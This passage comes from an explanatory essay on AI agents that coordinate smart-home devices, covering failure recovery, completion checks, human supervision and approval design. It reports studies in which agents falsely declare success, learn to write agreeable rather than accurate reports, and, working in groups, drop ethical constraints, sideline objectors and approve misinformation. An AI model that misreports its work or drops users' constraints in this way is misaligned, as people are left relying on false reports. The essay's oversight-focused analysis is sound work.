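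In the second scene, a scheduled evening routine proposed dimming the lights to 20%. The root agent kept the existing setting because it classed the work-from-home mode as an explicit request, which took priority over a schedule. Zhan and colleagues also describe the setting as "bright lighting that the user explicitly requested". But the person had never mentioned the lights. The system had inferred the setting from a remark about work and then given it the priority of an explicit request.

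The test counted the decision to keep the lights up as a success, and the result may have been right, since someone who is working probably doesn't want them at 20%. But the reason was wrong, and the same reasoning could easily produce a bad result elsewhere. If the person had set up the evening routine themselves, it would have been the only direct instruction about the lights, and the root agent would have overruled it in favour of a guess.

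None of the seven lease fields prevents this error. The free-text reason could contain it, because "explicit user request" looks like a sound justification to anyone who doesn't check the original message. A household record therefore needs to show the basis for each entry:

| Entry | Basis |
|---|---|
| "I have a call at nine and the flat is stuffy, get it ready" | The person's exact words at 7:00 |
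| The call is at nine | The person's words and the calendar |
| Air the study | An inference from "stuffy" |
| Heat the study to 20 degrees by 8:50 | An inference from the call and from earlier mornings |
| No vacuuming after 8:50 | An inference from the call |
| The window is shut | A report from the motor at 8:02 |

An inference in the shared record should give way to anything the person says later, and a program should ask before using one to overrule a direct instruction. If the person approves a plan that mentions 20 degrees, the program can mark that temperature as confirmed, but not guesses that the plan left out. Text from other sources, such as a calendar invitation or a web page, needs its own label because a device can mistake it for a command from the person.

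Each inference should also link to the words it came from. If the person says at 8:20 that the call is off, the program can drop the temperature target and the ban on vacuuming. It should keep the entry about airing the study, because the person also said the flat was stuffy.

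## Recovering from failures and checking that the whole job is done

A record that shows the basis for each entry also helps when a device fails, because the software can look up what the device was supposed to achieve and why. Suppose the speaker has to give the 8:50 reminder about the call, but at 8:49 it is offline. In general, the software can respond to a failed step in four ways:

- **Try another method on the same device.** If only the speaker maker's online service is down, the phone may still reach the speaker over Bluetooth.
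- **Move the task to another device.** If the speaker has no power, the phone can ring instead.
- **Revise the plan.** If the window motor starts 20 minutes late, no other device can recover the lost time, but the planner can shorten the airing.
- **Tell the person.** If the window jams, someone has to open it by hand.

Agents sometimes turn to a last resort before trying other options. In one customer-service example from *Bench2Robust* (2026), a model looked up a customer by name and postcode and got a garbled reply. The model immediately handed the case to a human, although it could have searched by email address.

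### When it is safe to try again

If a device's reply is lost, checking its status may not show whether it is safe to repeat the command. Suppose the orchestrator tells the washing machine to start a wash and gets no reply, and the machine's status is "idle". The command may never have arrived, it may be held on the maker's server and about to take effect, or the wash may have started but the status not yet changed. In the last two cases, sending the command again could lead to a second wash, which might run during the call.

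According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is safe if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the receiving system guarantees that it will ignore a repeat. Systems usually recognize repeats by a *key*, an identifier attached to the command, and act only once on commands with the same key. An "idle" reading doesn't meet either condition.

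Models often retry without this protection. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested them on simulated online services, including cases where a command took effect only after the model had stopped waiting for it. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

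The RetryBench tests also suggest that an ordinary program should manage the keys. The prompt showed the small model GPT-5.6 Luna both the right key, identified as such, and a wrong one. Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the wrong one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. These tests involved software services, and many appliances may not support keys. With those that don't, the orchestrator should wait and check again before resending.

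### Another method or another device

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Device Execution Through Stateful Control*, give a formal rule for when a task should move. Let g be the unfinished task, d the device that has it, and x_d the device's current condition. R_d(g; x_d) is the set of all the ways in which d could still complete g without breaking the request's constraints. The task should move to another device, d′, when

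R_d(g; x_d) = ∅ and R_d′(g; x_d′) ≠ ∅.

A task moves to another device when no workable method remains on the first and at least one exists on the other. If Bluetooth still works, the speaker has a workable method, so the reminder stays there. If the speaker has no power, it has no workable method, and the reminder moves to the phone. The laptop in the study isn't a valid choice if the person is in the kitchen, because they won't notice the notification. Deadlines are constraints too, so a Bluetooth connection that takes 15 minutes to set up can't deliver a reminder at 8:50.

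If both sets are empty for every device, the rule gives no answer, and the software has to revise the plan or tell the person. The rule also depends on the devices' true condition, which the software has to infer from failed attempts. A speaker that doesn't reply may have lost power, its internet connection or just one message.

Yao and colleagues' system, OctoNest, divides this work between device agents and an orchestrator. Each device agent can use up to three methods: direct commands to applications, a command line, and the controls on the screen. After each attempt, the agent tries another step, reports the task as done, or passes the problem to the orchestrator with the evidence it has gathered. The orchestrator can then move the task or change the rest of the plan.

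### How well OctoNest recovers

Yao and colleagues also built a test, CAPEBench, which has 158 instances based on 23 tasks and runs on two Linux computers and two Android phones. Some instances disable one method, some make a device unable to finish its task, and some do both. A run is perfect if it completes every required step correctly on a permitted device. OctoNest achieved this in 41.1% of runs, compared with 22.8% for a version of UFO³ that the researchers extended with the same three methods. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.3 to 28.8 percentage points.

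| Fault | Instances | OctoNest | Extended UFO³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| One method fails | 42 | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| The device can't finish | 36 | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Both kinds | 57 | 31.6% | 10.5% |

Based on group sizes calculated from the percentages, OctoNest's advantage under device-level faults rests on only 12 perfect runs against 7. OctoNest also did better when there were no faults, so part of its overall lead comes from carrying out ordinary steps more reliably rather than from recovery.

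In further tests on 82 of the instances, perfect runs fell from 43.9% to 30.5% when device agents reported only that a task had failed, and not why. Without the reasons, the orchestrator moved failed tasks to another device about half the time and retried them on the same device the other half. In the flat, an orchestrator that receives only "reminder failed" has no basis for choosing between Bluetooth and the phone. If the report were "no response on Wi-Fi or Bluetooth", the phone would be the clear choice.

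The share of perfect runs fell further, to 22.0%, when the orchestrator couldn't revise its plan, and to 14.6% when device agents couldn't change their initial choice of method and instructions. A task can still fail after moving to the right device. After device-level faults, the extended UFO³ reached the right replacement device slightly more often than OctoNest but completed the affected steps less often. It sometimes chose a method the new device didn't support or gave instructions that were too broad.

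CAPEBench is easier than a flat in one respect, because every fault leaves a way to finish the job and every device has another of the same type. The flat has no spare window motor or heater, so reassigning tasks there would mostly help with reminders. The same researchers designed both OctoNest and CAPEBench, and nobody has shown a similar advantage on household appliances.

### Faults in a smart home

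In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) prepared 50 cases of household faults in ten categories, including power failures, internet outages, sensors that disagree and automations that stop halfway. They tested six models on 25 of the cases, comparing each model's commands with a reference answer using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Scores on the fault cases ranged from 33.2% to 48.6%, while the best score on a sample of HomeBench's mixed instructions for several devices was 89.9%.

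Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that agents working in steps generally handle faults better than models that answer once, but their figures barely support this. Averaged over the six models, single answers scored 43.4%. ReAct, in which the model acts and then observes the result, scored 43.5%, and Reflexion, which adds reviews of past mistakes, scored 42.3%. For every model, the 95% intervals for the methods overlap. The scoring may also penalise a repair that would work but differs from the reference answer.

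The right repair can also depend on the time. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) describes a simulated power cut after which devices come back switched off, reset, with wrong settings or not at all. The agent must return each device to its state before the cut, starting with the critical ones. That order makes sense, but the earlier state can be out of date. If the power fails at 7:55 with the study window open and returns at 8:20, the window should by then be closed and the heater running. A recovery program should therefore aim for the state the current plan requires.

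### How whole jobs fail

A system can recover from every fault it detects and still leave the job unfinished. DevicesWorld, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how this happens. It contains 6,140 tasks on Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated home with 11 types of appliance. In one task, the system must fill in a web form on a computer using a code from one phone and a contact from another.

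Five systems attempted a fixed selection of these tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. UFO³ had the highest joint success, at 12.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 10.5% and Qwen3.7-Plus at 9.5%. These percentages are consistent with a selection of 200 tasks, which would mean UFO³ led by a single task. No system completed any task that involved all three of a phone, a computer and the home.

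Of the failed runs, 41.7% exhausted their budget of steps or time. Li and colleagues put each of these runs into one of three groups:

- In 44.6%, the agent couldn't find information it needed. One agent had read the policy and the spreadsheet on the computer but never found the right time in the phone's calendar.
- In 34.9%, it couldn't complete an operation, such as submitting a web form it had already filled in.
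- In 20.5%, it couldn't recover from an explicit error. Agents often changed a failed command slightly and got the same error again.

The other 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring success. These false completions fall into five types:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result is wrong | 45.1% | A scheduled command for an appliance exists but is incomplete |
| Results are missing or wrong on at least two devices | 25.7% | The appliance is set correctly, but the phone reply and the computer record are wrong |
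| The agent skips a required result | 29.2% for this and the next two rows | It finishes a spreadsheet but never sends the required text message |
| The result is in the wrong place | | A note is on the first phone instead of the second |
| The agent doesn't confirm that a result was saved | | It presses "Save", but no file exists |

The partial progress in about 28.7% of failed runs is of little use if the person relies on a false report. GPT-5.5 declared success in 75% of its failed runs. If it also declared success every time it succeeded, only about 15% of its declarations were true:

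12 / (12 + 0.75 × 88) = 12 / 78 ≈ 0.15.

Dividing the work created new errors. UFO³ skipped a required result in 20.4% of its false completions, far more often than the other systems. Sometimes its planner had never created a task for that result. Other times, a device agent reported that it hadn't produced the result but still ended with a "finish" signal, and the planner counted the task as complete. An orchestrator in the flat would make the same mistake if it accepted "finished: window jammed" as completing the airing task.

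In four of the five systems, a single model operated every device, so DevicesWorld provides little evidence about negotiation between device agents. Many failures were ordinary interface errors, such as problems with time pickers and dialog boxes. A heater that accepts structured commands avoids those errors, but an agent can still send it the wrong temperature.

In *JarvisGUI*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of using several devices from the effect of steps that depend on one another. They tested open models on phones and computers, with a larger model as planner. The best overall system completed 8 of 50 tasks with dependent steps on one device, 3 of 50 with independent steps on several devices, and 1 of 50 with dependent steps on several devices. The agents often skipped a step, such as transferring a file, and then continued as if they had done it.

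### Why UFO³ has three different scores

UFO³ scored far higher in its developers' test than on CAPEBench or DevicesWorld. None of the three scores is a general success rate, because almost everything about the tests differed:

| Test | Tasks | Models | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own | 55 requests, mostly office work and system administration | GPT-5 | People judge that the final result meets the request | 70.9% |
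| CAPEBench | 158 instances, 135 with a deliberate fault | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 | Every required step is correct and on a permitted device | 22.8% |
| DevicesWorld | Tasks across phones, computers and a simulated home | GPT-5.5 | Every final condition holds on every device | 12.5% |

Strict scoring explains much of UFO³'s low figure on CAPEBench, where it met 65% of the required final conditions on average but rarely completed a perfect run. The deliberate faults explain less, since only 30.4% of its runs were perfect even without them. On DevicesWorld, strict scoring can't be the main reason, because UFO³ averaged only 0.21 out of 1 even with credit for partial results. An older model can't explain that score either, because the DevicesWorld test used GPT-5.5, which is newer than the GPT-5 used in the developers' test.

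The software also changed between tests. Yao and colleagues added new methods to UFO³, and Li and colleagues used an adapter to translate UFO³'s output into DevicesWorld's format. Separating these effects would require running one version with one model on all three sets of tasks.

### Results with newer models

The DevicesWorld scores probably underestimate current models. On *OS-Omni* (2026), a later test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of 12 workflows that crossed platforms such as Windows, Android and the web, and GPT-6 Astra completed 7. With only 12 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's result runs from about 55% to 95%. The test also allowed 300 to 650 steps for each workflow, at least six times as many as DevicesWorld, and included no household appliances. Still, the difference is too large to treat the 12.5% on DevicesWorld as the limit of what such systems can do.

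Models that perform better don't necessarily report their failures more honestly. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had models write programs that control robots and then report whether the task had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 36.8% with one set of supporting software and 29.3% with another. Some of the other failed attempts reached a limit before the model reported anything, so they weren't all false claims of success.

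### What a completion check needs

An agent often already has the evidence that it failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot test, the coding agent Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs. A separate review of 23 tasks, using only the final images the agent had received, identified 70.2% of its false claims. Telling agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs that they claimed as successes only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Every action can succeed while the whole task fails, so a system also has to check the final result.

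For the flat, the check starts with **a list of required results**, each with a reading that can confirm it:

| Required result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The air is fresh | Carbon dioxide level in the study |
| The window is shut | A contact sensor on the frame |
| The study is at 20 degrees | A thermometer near the desk |
| The room will stay quiet | The vacuum is in its dock, and no wash is running or due to start during the call |

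The list has to come from the request and what the program inferred from it, not from the task graph. If the planner forgets to include the heating, a list copied from its graph will also omit the temperature, and the check will pass even if the room is cold. If the program misinterpreted the request, the list will still be wrong, so the person should see the list along with the plan.

The check then needs **a reading from each device after the action**, because a log entry for "close window" proves only that the orchestrator sent the command. A reading can also go out of date. On the morning when a stale command reopened the window at 8:11, a reading at 8:02 would have correctly shown it closed. Checking the whole list at 8:30 would have found the window open with half an hour left to close it and warm the room. Another check at 8:50 would have confirmed the result.

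Taking a reading doesn't ensure that the agent uses it properly. In one set of runs without deliberate faults, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) recorded 21 false reports of completion, 20 of them from agents that had checked the system's state beforehand. The study's remedy was a separate gate that accepted "done" only when a fresh reading met a fixed condition. If the condition didn't hold, the agent could try again for up to three rounds and about two minutes. After that, the task ended as "unverified". Heating a room takes longer than two minutes, so a household version would need limits based on the task's deadline.

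Finally, the person needs **a report of what is unfinished** while there is still time to act on it. If the system tells them "The study is aired and quiet, but it will be 18 degrees at nine", they can fetch a jumper or take the call in another room. The report should also distinguish failed results from those the system couldn't check. If the carbon dioxide sensor is offline, the air may already be fresh, in which case airing the study again just before the call would only make it colder.

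## How one person supervises many devices

A warning that the study will be just 18 degrees at nine is useful only if the person has time to read it and respond. Several of the flat's six devices may need attention in the same ten minutes, while the person is showering and making breakfast. Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for how many one person can handle.

### How many devices one person can look after

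Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots one person can manage *fan-out*, and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed the idea further. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give the basic model as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Neglect time* is how long a device can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to restore its performance so they can safely leave it again. If each device runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the person can help 10/2 = 5 other devices while the first one runs, so they can supervise 6 in all.

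One person can supervise more devices when each device can do more alone. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. According to Whetten and colleagues, the ratio in practice ranges from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

The formula assumes that the person has nothing else to do. Someone who can spare only a tenth of their time can supervise a tenth as many devices, so a fan-out of 6 falls to 0.6, less than one device. Suppose the person in the flat will spend two minutes on the devices between seven and nine. That allows one 20-second exchange with each of the six, and each device has to run unsupervised for the rest of the two hours.

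Switching between devices also takes time. If the person needs half a minute to work out what a device was doing before helping it, the interaction time rises to 2.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5.

Simultaneous alarms further reduce the number of devices one person can supervise. With a fan-out of 6, the person can just keep up if the devices need help one after another. But if a power cut makes all six need help at once, and each takes two minutes, the last waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5. If no device can safely wait more than 4 minutes, the person can look after only three. Household devices are likely to need help at the same time because they share a circuit, a network and often a manufacturer's server.

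An operator's average workload doesn't show how often several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed while learning to handle objects such as a test tube, and calculated that ten such robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these figures give no upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

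Supervising even a few robots can keep people busy. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a trial in which three operators supervised eight robots in a miniature industrial plant for ten minutes. Each operator intervened 16 times on average, or about once every 38 seconds.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a military research programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 at an urban training site in the United States. A single swarm commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed drones and ground robots that searched buildings and dealt with simulated threats.

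The commander started a prewritten plan or chose a *tactic*, such as surveying a building, and a central program could pick suitable robots nearby. The robots navigated for themselves, and a drone with a low battery could arrange its own replacement. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments. The commander's workload rose while they prepared a tactic and fell once they had issued it, but starting the prewritten plan barely changed their workload.

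Adams and colleagues estimated workload by combining data from wearable sensors with models of the parts they couldn't measure. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours.

The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came when the network was failing and the team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. The size of the swarm doesn't explain it, because later in the same shift the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the program to choose robots and had to select each one by hand. The program might have picked real drones instead of simulated ones, which could have endangered the safety crew.

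The study is less encouraging for an ordinary household than its title suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Commanding the swarm was the commander's only job, while other people changed the batteries, watched for danger and sometimes told the commander which tactic to use. The study estimated visual workload with a model, although the job depended heavily on sight.

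The result is still consistent with the fan-out formula, because a commander who gives one instruction to 20 robots has only one thing to supervise while the group works without help. "Get it ready" could work the same way for the flat, but a person who has to check which device received which part is supervising six devices again.

### What a supervisor needs

To supervise a device, a person needs to see its state, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it. In the swarm's interface, an icon showed each robot's battery level, connection and current task. The display could also show the robot's planned route, and the commander could stop the robot or send it back. A voice announced when a tactic had failed.

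One failure in the exercise showed how much the commander depended on updates from the robots to redirect them. The team launched a plan at 13:31, but the display received no updates, and some of the older drones soon began to fall out of the sky. The commander couldn't issue new tactics until the updates returned, and only began recalling those drones at 13:37.

In the flat, a screen might show "Window open, closes at 8:00" next to a button marked "Close now". Without "Window open", the person has to go and look. Without the closing time, they may think the system won't close the window and do it themselves. If the button works only through an orchestrator that has crashed, they can see the problem and predict that it will get worse, but they can't fix it from the kitchen.

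The screen shouldn't show everything. Adams argues that too much information overloads people, and the swarm's commander could hide whole classes of objects. For the flat, one line per device is probably enough, with devices that need help listed first.

### When the person says "stop"

At 7:30 one morning, the person finds the vacuum running and the heater on with the window wide open. They say "stop". If every device simply freezes in its current state, the heater keeps heating and the window stays open. Each device needs its own version of the command:

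| Device | If it only freezes | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | It stands still, which is usually harmless | Halt, and return to its dock later |
| Heater | It keeps heating | Switch off the element, and run any cooling fan until it is safe |
| Window | The study keeps getting colder | Close, if nothing is in the way |
| Washing machine | It still starts at eight as planned | Cancel the start |

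Adams and colleagues' ground robots waited where they were after finishing a task, while the drones flew back to the launch area because drones can't keep hovering until they're needed again.

In the flat, the orchestrator has to cancel all pending tasks and withdraw the permissions it has already granted before it turns off the heater, halts the vacuum and closes the window. Suppose the morning's task graph makes heating depend on closing the window. If the orchestrator closes the window before it cancels the graph, the scheduler receives a report that the window is shut and starts the heater again.

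Each device should also store its own stop procedure, so that the speaker can trigger all of them with one "stop" message even if the orchestrator has crashed. The speaker should then wait for confirmations and report what each device is doing. "The vacuum and heater are off, and the window is still closing" is more useful than "OK", because the person then knows to check the window in case it jams.

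The command "stop" is also ambiguous, since the person may have meant only the vacuum. Halting the vacuum and the heater for a minute does little harm, so the program can do that first and then ask about the rest. Closing the window is a new movement that could catch someone's hand, so the motor has to check for an obstacle first. The person may still want the study ready by nine, so the orchestrator shouldn't treat "stop" as "undo" and should ask whether to make a new plan.

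### When the person corrects a device by hand

Instead of speaking, the person might walk into the study at 7:20 and shut the window. The devices can tell that the person wants the window shut now, but not why or for how long. There may be a noisy lorry outside, in which case the window should open again when it leaves. The person may be too cold and have had enough fresh air for today. Or they may never want the window open on winter mornings.

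If the person shut the window because of the lorry, the heater should wait. If they shut it because they were cold, the heater should start now, and the orchestrator should cancel the rest of the airing. Only a lasting dislike of open windows should affect tomorrow's plan. The worst response is for the motor to treat the shut window as a fault and reopen it.

When a person overrides a device by hand, a sensible default is to keep the change for the current job and leave tomorrow's plan as it is. For example, if someone closes a window, its sensor reports that it was closed by hand, and the orchestrator records this as the person's own act and tells the heater's agent. If the person's answer would change the rest of the morning, the smart speaker can ask one question: "Shall I leave it shut and start the heating?"

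Repetition helps to distinguish a passing reason from a lasting one. Suppose the program starts with a 20% probability that the person dislikes open windows in winter. A person who does would shut the window on 90% of mornings, and one who doesn't would do so on 10%. After one morning, the probability of a lasting dislike is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

After the first morning, the probability that the person wants a new rule is 69%, so a program that changed the household's rules then would be wrong almost a third of the time. If the person shuts the window again the next morning, for reasons unconnected with the first day's, the probability rises to about 95%. The program then has good grounds to suggest a new rule, which the person can accept or refuse. Even at 95%, there is good reason to ask first, because the two mornings might not be independent. For example,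 a week of roadworks outside could lead the person to shut the window on both days.

### Which acts need approval

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of authority that a person can give an AI system. At the low end, the system only makes recommendations. Further up, it takes reversible actions with approval, and at the high end it changes things directly. Zhu and Cai propose widening this authority only where there is evidence that the system stays within its limits, detects its failures and recovers safely. They call this a heuristic and don't claim it is a tested law.

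**Approving every act** gives the person the most control in theory. Three tasks on the flat's critical path would need approval: opening the window, closing it and starting the heater. If the person takes five minutes on average to answer each request, the room is ready at 9:02 instead of 8:47, so the approvals alone make it late. With 12 requests each morning and one in 200 of them bad, the person sees a bad request about once every 17 days, and by then may be tapping "yes" out of habit without reading.

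**Approving only irreversible acts** reduces the interruptions, but someone has to decide which acts those are. Washing a wool jumper at 60 degrees is irreversible, and so is sending a colleague a message. A good test is whether the devices can undo an act's effect before it matters. Suppose the room has to be warm by nine. If a device opens the window at 7:00, the motor can close it again and the heater has time to warm the room. At 8:40 the motor can still close the window, but the heater can't warm the room in time. The program therefore has to apply the test when the device is about to act, because a permanent label on the window command would be wrong for part of the morning.

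**Reviewing afterwards** takes none of the person's time while the devices work. It suits small, recurring decisions, such as how long to air the study, because a correction today improves tomorrow's plan. The review comes too late to change the decision being reviewed, and it helps only if the person reads it.

A mixture works best for the flat. The person approves the whole plan once at seven, the devices act freely within it, and a program asks the person again before any act they couldn't undo in time. A device agent tries to solve a problem itself before passing it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator passes it to the person only if it can't solve the problem and the person's answer would change what happens.

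An option to intervene is little use if it comes too late. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove a person has effective control. If a "cancel" button appears at 8:55, the person can stop the heater but can't get the room warm in time.

### Reports that travel upwards

To reduce what the person has to read, Critch and Krueger propose hierarchies in which AI systems report to one another and finally to people, as staff in a business report to managers. In the flat, the window motor and the heater would report to the orchestrator, which would report to the person. People already understand this structure, and each report gives someone a chance to inspect the system.

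They also warn that systems under pressure to produce agreeable reports may do so even when no agreeable report is accurate. Suppose the household program learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each report. The person gives "Your study is ready" a thumbs-up at 8:50, before going in, but gives "The study is at 17 degrees because the window jammed" a thumbs-down, although that message is more useful. Over time, the program learns to write messages like the first.

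Collecting the rating after the call would help, because by then the person has sat in the room. Letting the person open the sensor reading behind each claim would also help.

Information can also be lost before the summary reaches the top if agents lower down stop passing on objections. This happened in a recent experiment with groups of AI agents.

### Why checking each device separately isn't enough

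*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared groups of agents with single agents running the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with the developer's published rules of behaviour. "Aligned" here means keeping to those rules.

In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US regulators had penalised. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 1, once for business value and once for how well it followed the rules.

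The other two tasks required working software, which the researchers scored by running it. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other had a limited budget and decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ethics score depended on how much misinformation the news program recommended and how many sepsis cases the hospital program missed.

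With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better on business and worse on ethics. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the difference almost vanished on two kinds of task and remained on the third. Each figure is the group's average score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
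| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents sometimes refused to write a harmful proposal, and these refusals received perfect ethics scores. But refusals explain only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores between single agents and groups on the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups also found the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

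Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main causes. One was that a manager agent divided the work, and any constraint it left out of a sub-task tended to be lost. For example, an agent preparing financial projections didn't consider whether the loans would harm the borrowers. Single agents, which had the whole problem, did consider this.

The second cause was that objections didn't spread. Some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored these objectors and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard less and less from the objectors. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Adding reviewers alone didn't close the gap.

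The result doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in groups. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its groups did worse than single agents on business. All the models are several versions old, and the progress from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that better models can shrink the gap. But the gap on the news task stayed the same, so better training did not reliably close it.

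Household jobs are also much milder than these. The researchers chose tasks that rewarded breaking the rules, and a job like airing out a study room rarely does. We therefore can't tell from the figures how often devices in a flat would ignore what a person cares about. The first cause applies more directly, because an orchestrator in a flat also divides work and can leave out a constraint.

Suppose the person asks the system to keep January's electricity bill low. The orchestrator tells the window motor to keep the heat in, the heater to use the cheapest hours and the ventilation fan to run as little as possible. Each agent follows its instruction and breaks none of its rules, so each passes when checked separately. But none of them is responsible for air quality, and by the end of the week the air in the flat is damp and stale, which the person would never have accepted.

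To find this fault, a tester has to run the devices together on the full request and measure both air quality and the bill. The tester can then give the same request to one agent that controls every device, as Shen and colleagues did. If that agent opens the window now and then and the group doesn't, the model can do the job, and the fault lies in how the group divided the job.
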